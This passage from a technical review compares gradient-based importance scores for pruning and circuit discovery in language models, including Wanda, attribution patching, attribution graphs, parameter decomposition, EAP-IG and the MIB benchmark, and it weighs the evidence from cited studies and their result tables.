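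| Heads removed | Random | Smallest weights | LLM-Pruner | Mask gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 72.4 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 66.9 | 81.1 | 84.5 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 63.2 | 77.7 | 79.5 |

Deleting 10% of the heads at random lowers the score by only about one point, so a small loss at that level is weak evidence for any ranking. At 50%, choosing heads by mask gradient leaves the score almost 10 points higher than choosing them at random, so the gradient clearly carries information about which heads BERT can do without, even when many are deleted at once.

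### Weight times gradient, second derivatives and Wanda

For a single weight $w$, let $g$ and $h$ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to it. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -wg + \tfrac12 w^2h .$$

First-order pruning scores use the absolute value or the square of $wg$, the product of a weight and its gradient. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) starts its history of pruning scores with Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method that uses the second derivative $h$ instead. It does so because training drives the average gradient towards zero, which leaves $\tfrac12 w^2h$ as the main term in the estimated change in loss when a weight is removed.

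Second derivatives take a lot of compute in large networks, so some methods replace $h$ with the average squared gradient over examples, known as the Fisher information. The score then becomes $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(wg)^2]$, which ranks single weights the same way as the first-order score if that score is squared on each example before averaging. Some scores called "second-order" therefore add no information beyond weight times gradient.

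Wanda, a common baseline for pruning language models, scores each weight without gradients, by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives. A weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 20 contributes 2 to its output, while a weight of 1 with an input of 0.5 contributes 0.5, so pruning by weight size alone would remove the weight that contributes more. Such mistakes are common in large language models because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest.

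Wanda is closely related to weight times gradient. Let $x_j(t)$ be input $j$ to a layer at token $t$, and let $d_i(t)$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output $i$. The two scores for the weight $W_{ij}$ are

$$|W_{ij}|\sqrt{\sum_t x_j(t)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\sum_t W_{ij}\,x_j(t)\,d_i(t)\Big| .$$

Both scores start from $W_{ij}x_j(t)$, the amount that deleting the weight removes from the output. Wanda measures the size of that change but not whether later layers use it. As *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and these all share the same slope $d_i(t)$, so leaving the slope out probably loses little. The omission could matter more when comparing whole heads or layers, and *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically studied Wanda for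 removing heads.

In *PALS*, Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) compare several of these methods on LLaMA-2-7B after deleting half the weights. They measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Perplexity rises from 5.33 to 43.05 when they delete the smallest weights, but only to 12.92 with Wanda and 13.45 with SparseGPT, which uses second derivatives of each layer's output error and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

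Reducing the error inside a layer doesn't always make a model better. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) adapted Wanda to score queries and keys together. Across 15 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this cut the error in the query–key products by an average of 60% when half the weights were deleted (50% sparsity), but the gains on tasks varied from model to model. Information about later layers could in principle help. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), a variant called Wanda++ adds gradients computed within each block and improves perplexity by up to 32%. Wanda++ also re-optimizes the blocks, so the gradients may account for only part of the improvement.

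### Gradient scores on LLaMA and Mistral

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*. They gradually deleted heads and neurons during fine-tuning until half of the model was gone, using one of three scores to choose what to delete. The third score estimates weight times gradient from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains two small matrices alongside each frozen weight matrix. Accuracy is the average over seven commonsense reasoning tests.

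| Score | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-7B accuracy (%) | Mistral-7B perplexity | Mistral-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 12.63 | 66.1 | 5.25 | 71.6 |
| Weight size | 32.59 | 52.8 | 26.64 | 56.5 |
| Weight times gradient | 30.45 | 56.3 | 18.12 | 64.1 |
| LoRA estimate | 28.46 | 56.6 | 15.36 | 64.2 |

Weight times gradient outperforms weight size as a pruning score in both LLaMA and Mistral. The Mistral comparison is more reliable, because two of the seven LLaMA accuracies for weight size are identical to results that Liu and colleagues list elsewhere for LLM-Pruner, which may be a copying error. On the other five LLaMA tests, weight times gradient leads by 2.2 points. The comparison also includes no activation-based score such as Wanda's.

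The rest of the pruning procedure can matter more than the score. LLM-Pruner also uses weight times gradient, but Liu and colleagues list its perplexity as 40.64 and its accuracy as 48.4% on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity. Those results are further from their own weight-times-gradient results than the results for weight size are. SlimGPT, which prunes layer by layer with a second-order method, does better than LLM-Pruner at every sparsity from 20% to 50%. The two methods differ in more than their scores, so this comparison doesn't show that gradient scores are worse.

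Deleting the highest-scoring weights tests the other end of the ranking. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) scored each weight by $-wg$, the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if that weight were set to zero. Zeroing about 1,500 of the 3 billion weights in LLaMA3.2-3B, chosen for extreme scores, brought performance close to zero on most of their coding, maths and commonsense tests. Zeroing the same number chosen by gradient alone or by weight alone did far less damage. This is good evidence that the product finds critical weights that the gradient alone misses.

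The sign of the score, however, was misleading. According to the first-order estimate, zeroing the weights with the most negative scores should have lowered the loss, but it broke the models too. The size of the score was informative even where the estimate was wrong.

### The gradient norm without the weight

Jamshidi and Shvets report the most striking result against gradient norms. They deleted between 45% and 55% of the weights in each layer of LLaMA-2-7B, about 50% on average, using Wanda to select the weights within each layer. They varied only the method of setting each layer's share.

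| Basis for each layer's share | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight-gradient norm | 47.32 |
| Weight times gradient | 38.61 |
| Random | 24.37 |
| Same share for every layer | 12.92 |
| Largest activations (99th percentile) | 10.96 |

They suggest that a small gradient may mean a layer has finished learning rather than that it is unimportant, and that a gradient can't predict the effect of deleting half the weights. Both explanations are plausible, but there are several reasons not to rely heavily on this table.

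The gradient results come from single runs, and another table in the paper gives 45.23 for the gradient norm. The printed formula also adds a multiple of each layer's importance to its share of deletions, which would prune important layers harder, while the text describes the reverse. If the experiment followed the formula, it used the gradient scores backwards. The damage is also surprisingly large, since perplexity reached only 31.58 when Jamshidi and Shvets let the activation-based shares range from 30% to 70%.

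In another table in *PALS*, each pruned model keeps the same fraction of the unpruned model's accuracy on four benchmarks, to within rounding: about 80.5% for weight size, 91.8% for Wanda and 93.3% for the activation-based shares. Separate measurements on four tests would be very unlikely to agree so closely. This raises a broader concern about the paper's data, and its gradient result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

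There is some separate evidence that gradient scores can do worse than random selection when the removed parts are large. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), Qwen1.5-7B had an average accuracy of 29.4% after whole layers were removed by a first-order score, compared with 35.5% after random removal. Removing a whole layer is probably too big a change for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

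Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GradMAP*, nevertheless remove whole layers by their squared weight-gradient norm, $s_i$, and report better results than earlier layer-pruning methods. GradMAP recalculates the norms after each removal and then adds a matrix that compensates for the missing layers, so the norm may not be what produces the gain. Its theoretical justification is a bound on the change in loss from removing layer $i$:

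$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\mathcal{L})^2\big] \le \frac{M_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\,s_i .$$

Here $M_i$ is the layer's largest output, and $\sigma_i$ reflects how strongly the layer's weights control that output. The paper argues that ranking layers by $s_i$ ranks them by their worst-case effect, because only $s_i$ varies across layers. But $M_i$ and $\sigma_i$ vary too, so a layer with a small gradient norm and a large output can have a higher bound than one with a large norm and a small output. Like the norm, the argument doesn't account for how much the removal takes away.

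The evidence is more favorable for attention heads. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) multiplies the gradient norms of each head's query, key and value matrices, deletes the head with the lowest product, then recalculates the scores and repeats. BERT's accuracy on financial sentiment fell from 96.8% to 90.1% after about 81% of its heads were deleted (117 of 144, as implied by the parameter counts). The accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger model of the same type, fell from 87.8% to 86.4% after 245 of its 384 heads were deleted. Deleting the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, as expected if the score is informative.

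This is the result closest to Ye's question in a pretrained model, and it is evidence against the idea that gradient norms fail in general. But it covers only text classifiers, and Guo and Sheridan compare their score with random deletion and with how spread out each head's attention is, but not with the mask gradient. Recalculating the scores as heads are removed may account for much of the success, because a redundant head's gradient can rise once the head that duplicates it is gone.

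### Whether gradients favor early layers

Ye found that the norm overrated heads in early layers. Studies of pretrained models have found no consistent pattern of this kind. Choi and colleagues found that pruning by the mask gradient removed BERT's lower-layer heads first, so early layers must have had low scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found almost the reverse, as heads in layers 0 and 1 were hardly pruned, especially under the LoRA estimate. In Datta and colleagues' models, the average of weight times gradient was usually higher in early to middle layers, but most of the extreme weights were in the last layers.

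These studies differ in their scores, component types and models, and none reports how the plain weight-gradient norm varies with depth in a pretrained language model. A high score in an early layer doesn't necessarily reflect a bias in the score, because early heads may matter more. Only ablations of heads at different depths could show whether they do.

### Fine-tuning, calibration data and averages

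Fine-tuning during or after pruning can repair the damage from a bad choice of what to prune. At 20% sparsity, Liu, Zeng and colleagues' pruned LLaMA-7B averaged 66.8% on the reasoning tests, slightly above the original model's 66.1%. They attribute the gain to pruning reducing overfitting, but the original model was not given the same fine-tuning, which could explain the gain by itself. Their LoRA estimate had a rank correlation of only slightly over 0.75 with the full-gradient score, yet the two produced nearly the same accuracy. Pruning followed by fine-tuning is evidently not a sensitive enough test to detect moderate differences between rankings.

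Even without fine-tuning, little damage to the model doesn't prove that each deleted part was unimportant, because the remaining parts may have compensated for its loss. Pruning also doesn't measure the effect of each component separately, so it can't show whether a score gets the sizes or order of those effects right.

All these scores except weight size depend on calibration data, the examples used to compute gradients or activations. Guo and Sheridan warn that unrepresentative examples can misrank heads. *GradPruner* (2026) argues that activation-based scores have the same problem on specialized tasks. Michel and colleagues found that the effects of removing single heads correlated above 0.5 between two datasets for the same task, which suggests that some head rankings carry over, but this result comes from ablations, not gradients. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether gradient-based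 pruning does more damage outside its calibration data than Wanda does. A fair test would calibrate both on the same text and compare the losses on other kinds of text.

Averages can also hide failures. On LLaMA-7B, pruning by weight size gave a perplexity only 7% higher than pruning by weight times gradient, but reasoning accuracy differed by 3.5 points. When Choi and colleagues removed half of BERT's heads, the mask gradient far outperformed random deletion on average. But it did slightly worse on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 59.5 compared with 61.0 for random deletion and 76.7 for the unpruned model.

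## Gradient attribution to learned features in large models

A high score for a head or neuron reveals little about what the model is doing if that component has several unrelated roles, so many researchers score learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero for any given token. The active features often have a recognizable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

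There are usually too many features to test one by one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, but ablating 300 per token on a 20-token prompt would take 6,000 forward passes for that layer alone. The slope of the output metric with respect to $f_i$ is the dot product of $v_i$ with the gradient at $x$, so one backward pass is enough to score every feature.

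### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared features' gradient scores with their exact patching effects in Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on the token embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, which gave about 620,000 features. They also scored the autoencoders' error terms as components, so that the analysis included whatever the autoencoders missed.

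The task was subject–verb agreement. Prompts such as "The teacher" were paired with counterparts such as "The teachers", and the metric was the log-probability of one verb form minus that of the other. On 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, attribution patching was generally accurate for both features and error terms. It underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, much as Nanda had found for whole layers of GPT-2 Small. Marks and colleagues compare the estimated and actual effects in scatter plots but do not report a correlation.

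The errors in the first MLP layer may be partly due to the size of the change that patching makes. The autoencoder for that layer uses about 5 active features per token, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers. Each feature therefore carries a large share of the layer's output, so patching one causes a large change, which a straight-line estimate is less likely to capture accurately.

Integrated gradients with ten points on the path were significantly more accurate, so Marks and colleagues used them for their main experiments. A single run could score many features if they didn't depend on one another, but features in successive layers needed separate runs. The compute therefore grows with the number of points times the depth of the network, which is practical for a model of 70 million parameters but much less so for a large one.

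They used these scores to repair a classifier. They had trained it to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it had learned to rely on gender. A person looked through the features with large estimated effects and picked out those unrelated to profession. Ablating these together raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and reduced the classifier's agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The gradient scores had evidently found features that mattered, although this doesn't test whether each estimated effect was the right size.

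### Attributions and ablations in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of a logit difference with respect to that activation. This gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. In their case studies, they also zeroed every active feature, one at a time, and found a correlation of 0.8 between the estimated and measured effects. Since the score estimates the effect of the same intervention they performed, the remaining disagreement comes from error in the linear approximation.

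In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the metric was the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The gradient score ranked the same five highest, in a slightly different order. Eight of its top ten features were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th, so selecting features by activity alone would probably have missed both.

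Templeton and colleagues call this example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, both methods sometimes picked out features related to trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, they found mostly input or output features, with no interesting intermediate steps. The 0.8 therefore comes from a small, selected set of prompts, but these cases aren't evidence against the gradient, because ablation gave similar results.

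Zero ablation is also a milder intervention on features than on heads, because sparse features are usually zero, so its effect should be easier to predict.

### How an attribution graph is built

A feature score shows that a feature matters to the output, but not which other features it works through. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps these connections in an attribution graph. The method avoids the errors of a linear approximation by first building a substitute model in which the connections are linear. The paper applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

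1. **Train a transcoder.** A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.
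2. **Fit the substitute to one prompt.** They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and add back its errors on that prompt as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values these had in the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original output, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only on that prompt.
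3. **Compute the connections.** The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to it. With everything nonlinear frozen or replaced, the connections into $t$ add up exactly to its input.
4. **Add up the indirect routes.** They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the connections into each feature to sum to 1. In matrix form, the influence along all routes is $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, where $A$ now holds the rescaled values.
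5. **Prune.** Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically leaves about a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 3 from one source, −1 from another and 0.5 from an error term. Its input and activation are both 2.5. Ablating the first source lowers the input by 3, to −0.5, as the connection predicts, but the activation falls by only 2.5 because a feature below its threshold is off. So even inside the replacement model, the gradient is exact only for a feature's direct input. It can be wrong about effects that pass through several features, because these can push features across their thresholds. The influence scores are even rougher because they ignore signs, giving the three sources shares of 67%, 22% and 11%.

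Freezing attention avoids the problem of saturated softmaxes by leaving out all effects that pass through them. When a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but omits why the model attended to that word, which is that "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to the correct option but omits how the model recognized that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this makes their graphs essentially useless.

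### Whether the replacement matches the original

Since the gradients inside the replacement model are close to exact by construction, most of the doubt concerns the replacement itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that an attribution graph explains the replacement first, and the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. Two systems can compute identical outputs in different ways.

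Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder combined them all into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model really builds up the signal layer by layer, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

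They checked the replacement against the original in several ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Full replacement, without error terms or freezing: same most likely next token as the original | 50% of prompts |
| Influence of one feature on another in the graph, against the effect of ablating the first on the second | Spearman correlation of 0.72 |
| Change one layer after a perturbation, in the local replacement and in the original | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalized squared error of about 0.4 |

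The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The test is demanding because errors build up from layer to layer and nothing corrects them.

The correlation of 0.72, an average over 20 prompts, is the most relevant number for gradient scores, but it probably overstates the graphs' accuracy. The interventions held attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they could not reveal the effects of changes in attention that the graphs omit. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the intervention adds the same vectors from which they computed the connection. The indirect effects are therefore the real test of the graphs, but the 0.72 appears to combine them with the direct ones.

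The third check is broader. If two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ of the true change's squared length, however the changes are scaled. An error of 0.4 therefore suggests that one layer later the replacement gets the size of the change about right and the direction only partly right. Both get worse over more layers, and the errors in size can become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. Holding the normalization factor constant helped RelP on IOI, where the patched stream probably keeps about the same length, but a perturbation that makes the stream longer would change the factor in the original model.

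The case studies look better than these averages. For example, when Haiku computes 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made it answer 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from a graph with separate routes for the tens and ones digits. But these tests are coarse, because they changed groups of features at once, often to the negative of their normal value or further, and typically at whichever layers gave the largest effect. Such results confirm the direction of a connection but give little evidence of its strength.

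Later work has mostly added tests of particular claims. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the image generator FLUX.1, ablates single features in the unmodified model, because a graph can be perfectly consistent inside the replacement model and still mispredict the original. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen looked for features a model uses to plan a rhyme, and required each one to represent the word before the model produces it and to causally affect that word. *CodeCircuit* (2026) reports that intervening on a graph's nodes can correct a model's logic when it writes code.

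*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trains a classifier to detect reasoning errors from the structure of attribution graphs and finds a strong signal. This shows that the graphs are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a substitute model that computes things differently from the original could still produce different graphs when the original makes an error.

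### From gradient attributions to learned importance

Parameter decomposition avoids substitutes by writing all of the model's own weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. The training procedure therefore has to identify which parts matter on each input.

The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used gradient attributions to choose which parts of the decomposition to train. It ran the model once, scored every part by gradient, and trained a fixed number of the highest-scoring parts to reproduce the original output. Errors in the scores do more harm here than in a search for important components, because they affect which parts are trained and can therefore change the decomposition itself.

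The method was hard to tune. The paper gives the gradient attributions as one possible cause and uses a saturated softmax as an example of how they fail. Saturated attention can't have caused the difficulty in these experiments, which used toy networks without attention, but it is a concern for larger models.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped gradient attributions. They define a part as causally important on an input to the extent that one cannot ablate it without changing the output. A small network predicts this importance, $g$, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply each part by a random factor

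$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$

and train the model to give the original output anyway. A part with $g = 1$ always stays intact, while a part with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. A penalty on $g$ pushes the predictions down, so a part keeps a high value only if the output suffers without it.

The random factors apply to all parts at once, so this is a form of joint ablation and can detect redundancy that gradients miss. In the earlier example $M = \min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$, the gradient and single ablation both assign zero to each component. If both components had importance $g = 0$, their random factors would sum to less than 1 half the time, and the output would drop. The two importances must sum to at least 1 to keep the output at 1 under every draw.

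The new method correctly decomposed toy models on which the old one had failed. But Bushnaq and colleagues also switched to smaller building blocks and removed the need to fix the number of active parts in advance. Any of these changes could have helped, so the improvement does not by itself show that gradients caused the earlier failures.

Random ablations will rarely find the most damaging combination when there are thousands of parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ablations adversarially, to do as much damage as possible, and use this method to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This is a real language model, but only about the size of the smallest Pythia.

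Learned importance also works for ordinary components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of components by training a mask to preserve the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes at once. They prove that the first training step amounts to a form of gradient × input, so the method's contribution comes from the later steps. On the circuit tasks of the MIB benchmark, it beat every method they tested, including exact patching of one component at a time. As with COAR, more accurate estimates of single-component effects would therefore not have been enough to match it. The learned ranking also benefits from training that resembles the test.

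Arora and colleagues' lead on the benchmark's hidden test set is hard to interpret. They scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, but a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Higher scores come from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The paper acknowledges this flaw and adds a second measure based on accuracy.

### Researchers who find little difference

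Some interpretability researchers report that gradient attributions, particularly integrated gradients, are almost identical to the results of ablating each component. They have seen this in transformers and in Mamba, a different type of language model, and think this is why gradient methods replaced slower searches that ablate connections one by one. In their experience, interpreting the scores is the hard part.

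Critics reply that a softmax saturates where the model is most certain. A method that fails there would miss what the network has learned to do most reliably, which may be what is most important to explain. How often this happens in current large models is an open question, but Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the keys and queries of Pythia-12B.

The difference in what each group scores helps reconcile these experiences. Marks et al. and Templeton et al. scored features of layer outputs and the residual stream. These features can affect the output by many routes, and a saturated softmax blocks the gradient along only some of them. Parameter decomposition also has to score the query and key matrices, which act only through the softmax, so saturation can hide their importance entirely.

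## From component scores to circuits

To turn scores into a circuit, researchers rank the components or connections by the size of their scores, keep those above a cutoff, and ablate everything else to check that the circuit is faithful.

Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. In the earlier example $M = \min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$, setting either component alone to zero leaves $M$ at 1, so a perfect estimate of each component's score is zero. A circuit chosen from these scores would omit both components, and the output would fall from 1 to 0.

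Inaccurate scores can also produce the right circuit. Suppose three of ten components have effects of 8, 2 and 2, which the gradient estimates as 2, 8 and 2, and the other seven have effects and estimates of zero. The squared correlation between effects and estimates is only 0.14, but keeping the top three components by either measure gives the same circuit.

### Edge attribution patching

Many circuit searches score the connections between components, called edges. The edge from one attention head to a later one carries the earlier head's direct contribution to the later head's input. Patching the edge changes that contribution and leaves the earlier head's other connections unchanged.

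Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to the activation that each edge carries. They average the absolute values of the scores over prompt pairs and keep the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Like attribution patching of components, EAP needs three passes per prompt pair, regardless of the number of edges.

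EAP was compared with ACDC, the slower search that patches edges one by one, on three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. Circuits that earlier researchers had mapped for each task served as the correct answers. EAP was better than ACDC at separating circuit edges from the rest on two of the tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities move. EAP can't use that metric because the divergence is at its minimum in the unmodified model, so every gradient is zero.

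EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between the estimated and measured effects of patching edges. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which reflects large errors on individual edges more than the general twofold overestimate they infer from it. The slope is the correlation, here 0.52, times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had almost the same spread.

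Such poor estimates could still beat a search that uses patching, for several reasons. Choosing a circuit requires only that each edge fall on the right side of the cutoff. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. ACDC also tests each edge after removing others, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. Finally, the results were compared with circuits mapped by people, which even perfect estimates of patching effects might not reproduce. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect.

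The errors did matter somewhat. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept recovered the documentation circuit better than EAP alone.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

EAP relies on the gradient at a single point, so it can miss edges where the metric is flat. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which instead averages the gradient over several inputs, or steps, between the contrasting prompt and the original. With one step, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. With two, it still gave unfaithful circuits on the year task. With three or more, faithfulness was similarly high on all three tasks tested. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps to leave a margin, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP.

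They also found that EAP-IG doesn't accurately approximate patching effects. More integration steps wouldn't fix this, because the method changes the whole input, and therefore all the components together, instead of patching one edge alone.

This may be an advantage when choosing a circuit. A faithfulness test corrupts many edges at once, so slopes measured with other components partly corrupted are relevant to it. In the example $\min(1, a+b)$, each component gets half the loss, so the circuit keeps both.

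### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare such methods on the same tasks. Its circuit tests use GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Not every model is tested on every task; GPT-2 Small, for example, is tested only on IOI because it answers just 6% of the colour questions correctly.

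Faithfulness depends on the ablation method, so MIB fixes one: it patches every edge outside the circuit with its value on a set contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and draw a curve through the results.

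They summarize the curve in two ways. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under it, where higher is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and a line at 1, where 0 is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help the model perform well, and CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a version of the GIM paper, objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer.

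Exact patching of every edge was feasible only in the smaller models. The table gives CMD for three tests and results on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge outranks a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
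|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Exact patching is slightly better than the other methods on GPT-2 Small and much worse than EAP everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. Neither explanation fully accounts for its score of 0.28 on the known circuit. Noise from a small sample should push the score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the method may have made a systematic error in ranking edges.

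EAP-IG had the best average results on the benchmark, but by CMD it beat EAP on only four of the eleven model–task combinations, did worse on three and tied on four. Most of its average gain over EAP came from IOI in Qwen-2.5.

Whether the score estimated the effect of the same intervention the test used mattered more. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated the effect of patching from the contrasting prompt, which is the test's intervention, and 0.29 when it estimated the effect of mean ablation.

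### Matryoshka Attribution

Estimating the effects of single patches is only an indirect way to find a circuit. Matryoshka Attribution, the learned ranking mentioned earlier (published in September 2026), trains for that goal directly. At each training step, Arora and colleagues draw a random circuit size $k$ and turn the scores $s_i$ into weights

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

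where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a size of one gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a size of two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component's output is then a mixture, with a share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and the rest from the contrasting prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for small and large circuits.

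The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All the scores start at zero, so every component has the same weight, $t = k/n$, where $n$ is the number of components. The model is then at one point on a path between the two prompts, and the gradient for each score depends on the component's slope there times its change in activation. Averaging over random sizes averages this product along the path. With plain gradient descent, Arora and colleagues prove that the expected first update is proportional to integrated gradients with a weight of $6t(1-t)$ at each point, minus the average over all components. (This holds up to an error that shrinks as the number of components grows.)

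In later steps, the model is no longer equally corrupted everywhere, so a component's gradient depends on which other components the current ranking would keep. Training can therefore account for redundancy and other interactions.

The next table gives averages over the benchmark's 12 model–task pairs, counting addition and subtraction as separate tasks. Arora and colleagues added compactness, a measure based on accuracy. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale.

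| What it scores | Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| | RelP | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| | Exact patching, corrupting a clean run | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| | Exact patching, restoring a corrupted run | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| | Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| | Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
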